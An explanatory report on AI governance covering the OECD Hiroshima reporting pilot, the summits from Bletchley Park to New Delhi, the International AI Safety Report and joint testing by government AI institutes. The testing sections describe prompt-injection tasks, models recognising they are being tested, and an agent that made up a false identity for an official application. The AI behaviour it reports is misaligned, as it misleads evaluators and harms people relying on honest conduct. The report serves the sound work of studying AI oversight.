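Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true; the organisation attests to that. The OECD displays participants under a "HAIP Brand", but says that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. It can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, but since staff do not examine the answers, someone else would have to discover the problem first.

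The scheme also doesn't limit how much risk a company may take. A developer could truthfully report that it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and releases them regardless of the result, and its report would still be complete.

A company faces few consequences for not reporting. The pilot's rules require a new report at least every 12 months, and an organisation that misses this may lose its listing. By the end of November 2026, nine of the first 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a second report, but their first reports were still on the OECD's website. Meta, which also develops advanced models, has not reported under either version, and the scheme has no penalty for that.

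### The argument over voluntary reporting

Supporters say that common questions make companies easier to compare. A hospital choosing between two suppliers, for example, could look up how each handles security incidents. Comparison was difficult in the first round. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a specific model. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make comparison easier, but they do not show how well a practice works.

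Comparison is also supposed to create peer pressure, because a company that sees its rivals doing more may want to catch up. Ranking the reports would be the most direct way to apply that pressure, but participants told the OECD that they strongly objected to it because it could penalize companies for being honest and discourage others from taking part. This is a reasonable concern for a voluntary scheme, in which a company that admits a weakness could look worse than one that hides it. But without some way to tell good reports from bad ones, a company gains little by being careful.

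A third argument is that one report could serve many regulators. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a business software company, makes a version of it in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). Goldman calls differing national rules a primary hurdle to responsible use of AI, and wants a common framework and language. Goldman speaks for a company that sells in many countries, would save money if their rules were more alike, and helped develop version 2.0. For now the saving is limited, because the OECD says taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. A company that must report under the EU's AI Act still has to do so, although it can reuse some of the work.

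The best evidence for the scheme comes from several participants, who told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. An organisation can gain these benefits even if no outsider reads its report, and they are probably greatest for organisations that had never written their practices down.

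The main objection is that companies choose what to disclose. The gravest risks the code covers, such as help with weapons, come mainly from frontier models, and the few companies that develop these have the most to lose from a frank answer. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, despite having the staff to give more, and refer readers to documents they control. The study discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give money to Brookings and that one of its contributors has since joined Amazon. These possible conflicts of interest would tend to soften criticism of the large developers, so they are little reason to doubt this finding.

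CAIDP belongs to the group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, and it called the first reports a meaningful step. It also told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal protection, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. At their summit in Canada that month, the leaders instead launched a plan to spread the use of AI, and cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build the trust this would need. The OECD made a similar case for version 2.0. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that letting more organisations show their focus on security and accountability would contribute to AI adoption.

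Governments could make the reports more effective without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider good reports when they buy AI systems or award funding, and that organisations say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. A ministry that adopted both suggestions would give developers a commercial reason to answer fully, and would have some assurance that the answers were true.

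## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the second of four international AI summits, in May 2024, sixteen companies went further than the Hiroshima code and promised to set levels of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. Each host chose its summit's title and most of its agenda, and the subject changed a great deal in just over two years. The table shows the text that the most governments signed at each summit.

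| Summit | Host | Text | Signatories | Which of the US, UK and China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | All three |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries at first, later 61, with the EU and the African Union Commission | China |
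| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at first, later 91 in all | All three |

### Bletchley Park

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hosted the first summit, and the Technology Secretary opened it. All the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). New Zealand also agreed to it in October 2024.

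*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses mainly on "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some specialised systems that could be as harmful. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They included China, the United States, Brazil, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

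In the Bletchley Declaration, governments set out to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop their own policies suited to those risks. They accepted that these policies might differ "based on national circumstances", so the declaration requires nothing specific of any country. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but set no deadline.

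A smaller group made a separate statement on testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. China is not on the list, although it had signed the declaration. Government institutes later took over much of the practical work on testing.

### Seoul

The science ministries of South Korea and Britain hosted the ministers' day in Seoul. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU had met the day before and adopted the Seoul Declaration. It presents safety, innovation and inclusivity together as aims of AI governance, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

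Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government, these would mark the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as another possible threshold. China did not sign this time. The statement governments issued in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds and no mention of the plan to develop them.

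The companies' promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more detailed. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu of China, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The table summarises the eight clauses, using the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

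| Clause | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a model learns in training |
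| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | Keep to clauses I to V, and assign people and resources to the work |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government |
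| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models and its framework |

Clause IV is the strongest promise any company has made at the summits, but its effect depends on earlier steps that the company also controls. The company first decides what level of risk would be intolerable, such as how much help its model could give with a cyber-attack. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and judges how much risk remains. It has to stop only if it estimates that the remaining risk is above its own threshold, so a company that sets a high threshold may never have to stop.

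The commitments put some limits on this freedom. Companies should take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company may change its approach but must publish its reasons. A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so the commitments give Kenya no particular role in setting thresholds for an American model that Kenyans use.

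Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the Seoul commitments would "ensure" that companies were transparent and accountable, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). No regulator can enforce the commitments, so they could not guarantee this. Outsiders can at least read the companies' safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria.

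### Paris

President Macron hosted the third summit, and India co-chaired it. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and information technology ministry and Henri Verdier of France's foreign ministry, describes the preparations. Singh and Verdier led a working group on governance that brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. The group spent seven months looking for points of agreement.

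The summit's statement lists wider access to AI first among its priorities, which also include jobs, the environment and avoiding market concentration. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities, and again in a short paragraph that praises the first two summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only kind of risk mentioned in that paragraph is to "information integrity". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic". The summit's practical results were a platform to support public-interest AI, plans for a network of observatories on jobs, and an observatory on AI's use of energy.

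The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including China. Climate Action later counted 61, so some governments apparently signed after the summit. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The American reasons for not signing come from a speech by Vice-President JD Vance. He told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025), warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*), and said that partnering with authoritarian governments "never pays off in the long term" (Tech.co, *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*). Vance was objecting to regulation and to China more than to the statement, which would not have regulated anyone. A year later the United States endorsed a declaration that China had also endorsed, so China's signature was probably not the deciding factor.

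Britain said little on the day, but a government spokesperson then explained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. This was almost the opposite of Vance's complaint that other governments worried too much about safety. That same month, Britain added the word "security" to the name of its testing institute.

### New Delhi

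India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology led the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The New Delhi Declaration contains voluntary principles under seven headings, or "Chakras" (CADE, 2026, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*). One covers secure and trusted AI, and most of the others concern economic growth, science, skills, and access to AI and the resources needed to build it.

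Governments could read a draft of the declaration before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that Council staff sent to national officials in the telecommunications working party. The sentence that introduces the participants has a placeholder for the number of countries in this draft, but no number in the version that NewsX (2026) printed after the summit.

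The reported number of countries and organisations supporting the New Delhi declaration kept changing. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91 countries and organisations. The United States, the United Kingdom and China are among them (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

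The declaration is easier for a sceptical government to accept than a text about catastrophic risk, because its principles are voluntary and it emphasises respect for national sovereignty. Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and said India had secured more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment.

### The International AI Safety Report

Much of the scientific work that governments promised at Bletchley goes into the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute provides staff for the report's secretariat, and the government has agreed to keep providing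 a secretariat until the report has a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Governments take part in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley can nominate a member, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report lists the panel's members as of July 2025. Some were officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI and the chief scientific adviser at Britain's science department. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics, and Japan chose a senior executive at Sony. The OECD's nominee was Audrey Plonk, a deputy director of its science and technology directorate.

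The panel advises but does not control the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Under these rules, Bengio chose the writers, and the panel met at least twice to comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus, but Bengio made the final decision if the panel could not agree. Members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. Governments could therefore record dissent but, unlike at the OECD, could not block a finding. For the second report, researchers, companies and civil-society groups also reviewed drafts, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

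The rules also require the report to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations. This probably makes the report easier for governments with very different laws to support. If it recommended licensing AI developers, for example, nominees from countries opposed to licensing would have a reason to dispute the evidence behind it. But the report therefore leaves ministers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": they may choose ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

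Despite its neutrality, the report did not keep every government's support. A lawyer from the US Commerce Department was on the panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the US objected to the findings or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

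*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were turning some of them into law. There was little evidence of how well the measures work, partly because developers and users report few incidents. Tests before release had become less reliable because models could more often distinguish a test from real use. Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The report concluded that several layers of protection are more robust than any single one.

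They also compared the frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025. These differ widely in what the company would do at the most serious level of risk. OpenAI would halt development until it had adequate safeguards. Amazon would not release a model to the public without them, and Microsoft would require further review and measures to reduce the risk.

In 2025 several developers acted on such policies by adding safeguards to new models before release, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Seoul commitments depend on each developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check that decision before a release.

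### Dilution, or the price of more signatures

The titles of the summits went from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", and the texts changed too, which critics saw as dilution. According to The Straits Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell felt that the Paris summit had shifted its focus from risk to "commercial opportunities". The newspaper attributed the change mainly to American pressure and partly to France's wish to promote its own companies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Lawfare describes a similar change at the G7, from concern about safety to messages about prosperity.

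The alternative explanation is that more governments joined, many with different priorities. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that the United States and China produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, and estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A ministry in these regions has little influence over how an American company tests its models, but it can train teachers or negotiate for computing power. In a foreword to the 2026 report, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions.

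Wider membership explains the weak declaration in New Delhi better than it explains the reduced attention to safety in Paris. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda had all signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so governments outside the rich world were willing to discuss frontier risks. In Paris the hosts gave safety less space, yet Britain and the United States, two of the governments most involved in testing advanced models, still did not sign. About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, including Britain and the United States, but the declaration committed them to little.

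Work on frontier risks continued outside the declarations. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concentrates on these risks more than the first edition did. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid overlapping with a new UN scientific panel. The main loss was the ministers' plan for shared thresholds. Without them, companies decide for themselves which risks are intolerable, and two developers can treat equally dangerous models differently.

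### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups can take part in consultations and other events beforehand.

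Switzerland's department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit, working with the foreign and economic affairs departments. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda or political outcomes. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

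## Government testing institutes and their joint tests

The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reports both rely on developers' own accounts of their models. Several governments have set up institutes to test models, so that ministers have evidence from someone other than the developer. A government may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as how hostile states break into computer networks.

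### The institutes and their powers

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November 2026. At that time, the institute's website still listed it under the science department, although a move to the Cabinet Office was planned.

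Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Leading developers have still let it test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit it with attracting top technical staff to government, although it pays less than the private sector.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST publishes guidance and does not regulate companies, so the centre depends on developers' co-operation.

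The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it and fine a provider that refuses.

The institutes' resources vary as much as their powers. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. It can write tests and judge a model's answers, but would probably need a partner to run a large test.

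### The Network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies develop some of the leading models that anyone can download.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected the Network's "evolving priorities" and a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name does not suggest that members will declare any model safe. It also omits the word "safety", which the British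 and American governments had already removed from the names of their own institutes. The omission may have helped to keep the United States in the group.

Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. In February 2026 its AI Security Institute published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points that members agreed on. For example, they agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members had not agreed on how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or on how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it.

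### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The exercises were meant mainly to compare methods, so they were not official safety ratings of the models.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and performance in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
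| Published February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| | Mistral Large | Cybersecurity tasks, some of them translated | UK |
| Published July 2025 | One large closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents, in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
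| | Two unnamed open models | Cybersecurity tasks for agents | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on harmful requests in detail. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for it. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. A separate AI model judged each response, and speakers of the language then checked its judgements.

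On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of request.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreements were over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge accepted these because of the warning.

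In the 2025 exercise on agents, the institutes gave each model simulated tools, such as e-mail or a payment service, and 156 tasks in each language. Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were innocent requests in which the agent encountered a hidden malicious instruction or could reveal private information by mistake. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

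These pass rates do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work out how to complete one. Seah and colleagues report that agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because they struggled with the tools. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

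Members did unequal shares of this work. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran them and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, so national wealth does not fully explain which members ran models. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States did not take part in the 2025 exercise on agents, although the cybersecurity team used software that the American centre had written.

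### One model, three sets of scores

The 2024 pilot shows most clearly how results can differ, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model. The table gives the scores reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after corrections | Reading | Instructions for the reading test |
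|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning but no examples |

The mathematics score is the percentage of school word problems that the model answered correctly. All three institutes showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart.

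The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on response length. A program can mark a correct answer wrong if it looks for the number in the wrong place or cuts the model off before it finishes. Once the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

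The difference on the reading test had another cause. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes used the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gives. An answer that contains no errors but leaves out half of the correct answer scores about 67 out of 100.

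The American team spent extra time improving its instructions for this test, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, and the margins of error were less than half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. No team had made a mistake, but the American score is closer to the best the model could do, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help.

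The difference could matter a great deal if governments adopt the shared risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. If the threshold on a test like this were 80, the same model would cross it in the US institute's results but not in the UK's or Singapore's.

Translation and human judgement can also make results differ. In the exercise on harmful requests, a translator changed "Hello" to "Helo" in a Malay prompt that asked the model to translate the English word into Spanish. The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. When reviewing similar answers to one question, the French reviewer thought the answer gave usable instructions for wrongdoing, but the English reviewer thought it was too vague.

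Such disagreements were less common than real differences in what the models wrote. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to the content of the responses. The language comparisons are therefore a useful general guide, but a gap of a few points may come from the translation or the reviewer.

### What a shared method has to fix

The institutes applied some lessons from earlier testing to the early 2025 cybersecurity tests. They agreed on their instructions in advance and all used Inspect, software that the British institute had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with making reviews faster and more thorough.

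In July 2026 the Network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Under the guide, evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may vary the instructions and settings to find out what each model can do at its best, since wording that suits one model may not suit another, but they should record every change and its effect. They should also check a sample of the automated scores against human judgements.

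The guide would probably have prevented the confusion over the mathematics scores. To produce a single reading score, the institutes would also have had to agree whether to measure the model's best or ordinary performance. Governments would need to settle that question before applying a common threshold.

They would also need to agree how many times to run each test. In the 2025 cybersecurity exercise, each agent tried every task ten times. In the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 39 tasks and the other on 45, so a single attempt can give a misleading result. The fraud and leakage results, however, come from one run for each model and language.

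Testers also need to pay attention to settings, whose effects vary. Changing the instructions made no significant difference in the 2025 cybersecurity exercise, but it had made a large difference in the pilot's reading test. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. The analysis and the summary by Seah and colleagues name different models as the one affected. Agents also ran into problems with the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been the testers' fault.

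The 2026 guide covers only tests that a computer can score, mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Governments most need comparable results on these subjects because they bear directly on severe risks. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

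Secrecy will make joint testing harder. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. If those questions were published, someone could misuse them, or a developer could train its model on the answers. But a government that cannot see another's questions has to take the score largely on trust. The institutes could share such tests privately, although some may be unwilling. Even a complete testing method would remain advice unless governments wrote it into law or a standards body turned it into a technical standard.

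### Test results and behaviour in use

Two institutes could agree on a model's score and both be wrong about how the model will behave in use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report to argue that tests often fail to predict real-world performance. Scores can be too high, for instance if the model saw similar questions during training, and test conditions can differ from real ones. A company may also add filters, tools or instructions to a model before selling it, so customers use a different system from the one the institute tested.

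Models that recognise a test are a particular problem. In the English part of the exercise on agents, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in which the larger model appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, and at least five in which the smaller one did. One agent created a false identity and used it in an official application, then added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It may have complied because it treated the task as an exercise. A model could also behave better in a test than it would with a real customer.

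Unrealistic tools caused much of this awareness. For example, a simulated search tool for the software site GitHub did not accept commands that work on the real site. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools. These should help, but some agents noticed the simulation without any obvious clue from the tools. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so more realistic tools may not keep up.

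A good test result is weaker evidence than a bad one. A model that helps with fraud in a test is clearly able to do so, but when a model refuses, the institute still does not know whether it would refuse a real criminal. Institutes can reduce this uncertainty by studying the model's reasoning and its behaviour after release, but both depend heavily on what the developer lets them see.

### Access on the companies' terms

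The main objection to the institutes is that they depend on the companies they test. A company that dislikes an institute's findings can withhold its next model, and staff who know this may soften their criticism. Companies also fund some of the British institute's work. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI under control, had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also support the project. The money doesn't pay for the institute's tests, but it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

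Access can also depend on a foreign government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another explanation: "Because they're American companies." Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for British testing twice in a month.

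The White House withdrew its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Developers now release models so often that an institute could miss one entirely even in that short time. Parliament could make testing a condition of releasing a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there later than elsewhere.

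Defenders of the voluntary arrangement point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described changes they had made to their safeguards after the British and American institutes reported weaknesses. The institutes had no power to order these changes, so their good relations with the companies evidently helped. But the public cannot tell how many weaknesses the companies left unfixed or whether an institute ever persuaded a company to delay a release.

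An institute can test open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download and run them. The joint exercises relied mostly on such models. They are usually less capable than the best closed models, but the gap is narrowing. The British institute found that leading open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the institute lost pre-release access to closed models, it could still study the same abilities in open ones, but only months after customers had begun using the closed models.

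## From a UK government code to an international standard

The institutes' testing guide is only advice, but contracts, audits and laws can refer to a technical standard. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the lead department for AI, published a voluntary code on AI cyber security in January 2025. Within eleven months, a European standards body adopted a standard with nearly the same text.

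The code is about protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Some people asked DSIT to add requirements on ethics, bias and safety, but it declined because other teams dealt with those subjects.

### The evidence and the consultation

The work began with guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart published in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. According to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the department then commissioned an assessment of how attackers could exploit AI systems, reviews of existing research and advice, and a survey of 350 British organisations. Some threats are specific to AI. For example, an attacker can "poison" a model by planting malicious material in its training data, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI system will later read.

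DSIT concluded that many organisations adopting AI did not know what security to expect from developers. It proposed a voluntary code, followed by a global standard based on that code. It hoped that developers would use good security to win customers.

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the plan, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Five responses came from governments, according to NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, and officials also held 12 workshops.

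The 80% is weaker support than it looks. One question covered the voluntary code, the global standard and the choice of standards body, so respondents could not support only part of the plan. DSIT also counted each response once, so the one from techUK (2024), a trade association, counted the same as an individual's. techUK reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once.

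Respondents were much less sure about the content. Only 45% of those who answered thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, although DSIT called this "a majority". The department kept the code short and commissioned a separate guide with examples.

Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied that it believed the damage from a successful attack would exceed the cost of good security. That is plausible, but comparing the two also requires an estimate of how likely an attack is and how much the code would reduce that likelihood.

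### How a standard is made

Many international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies, usually one per country. Britain's is the British Standards Institution. A ministry that wants an ISO standard has to work through its national body, usually by sending experts to a committee that also includes companies and universities. Experts from several countries write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from actively participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single government therefore cannot block an ISO standard, although it could block an OECD text.

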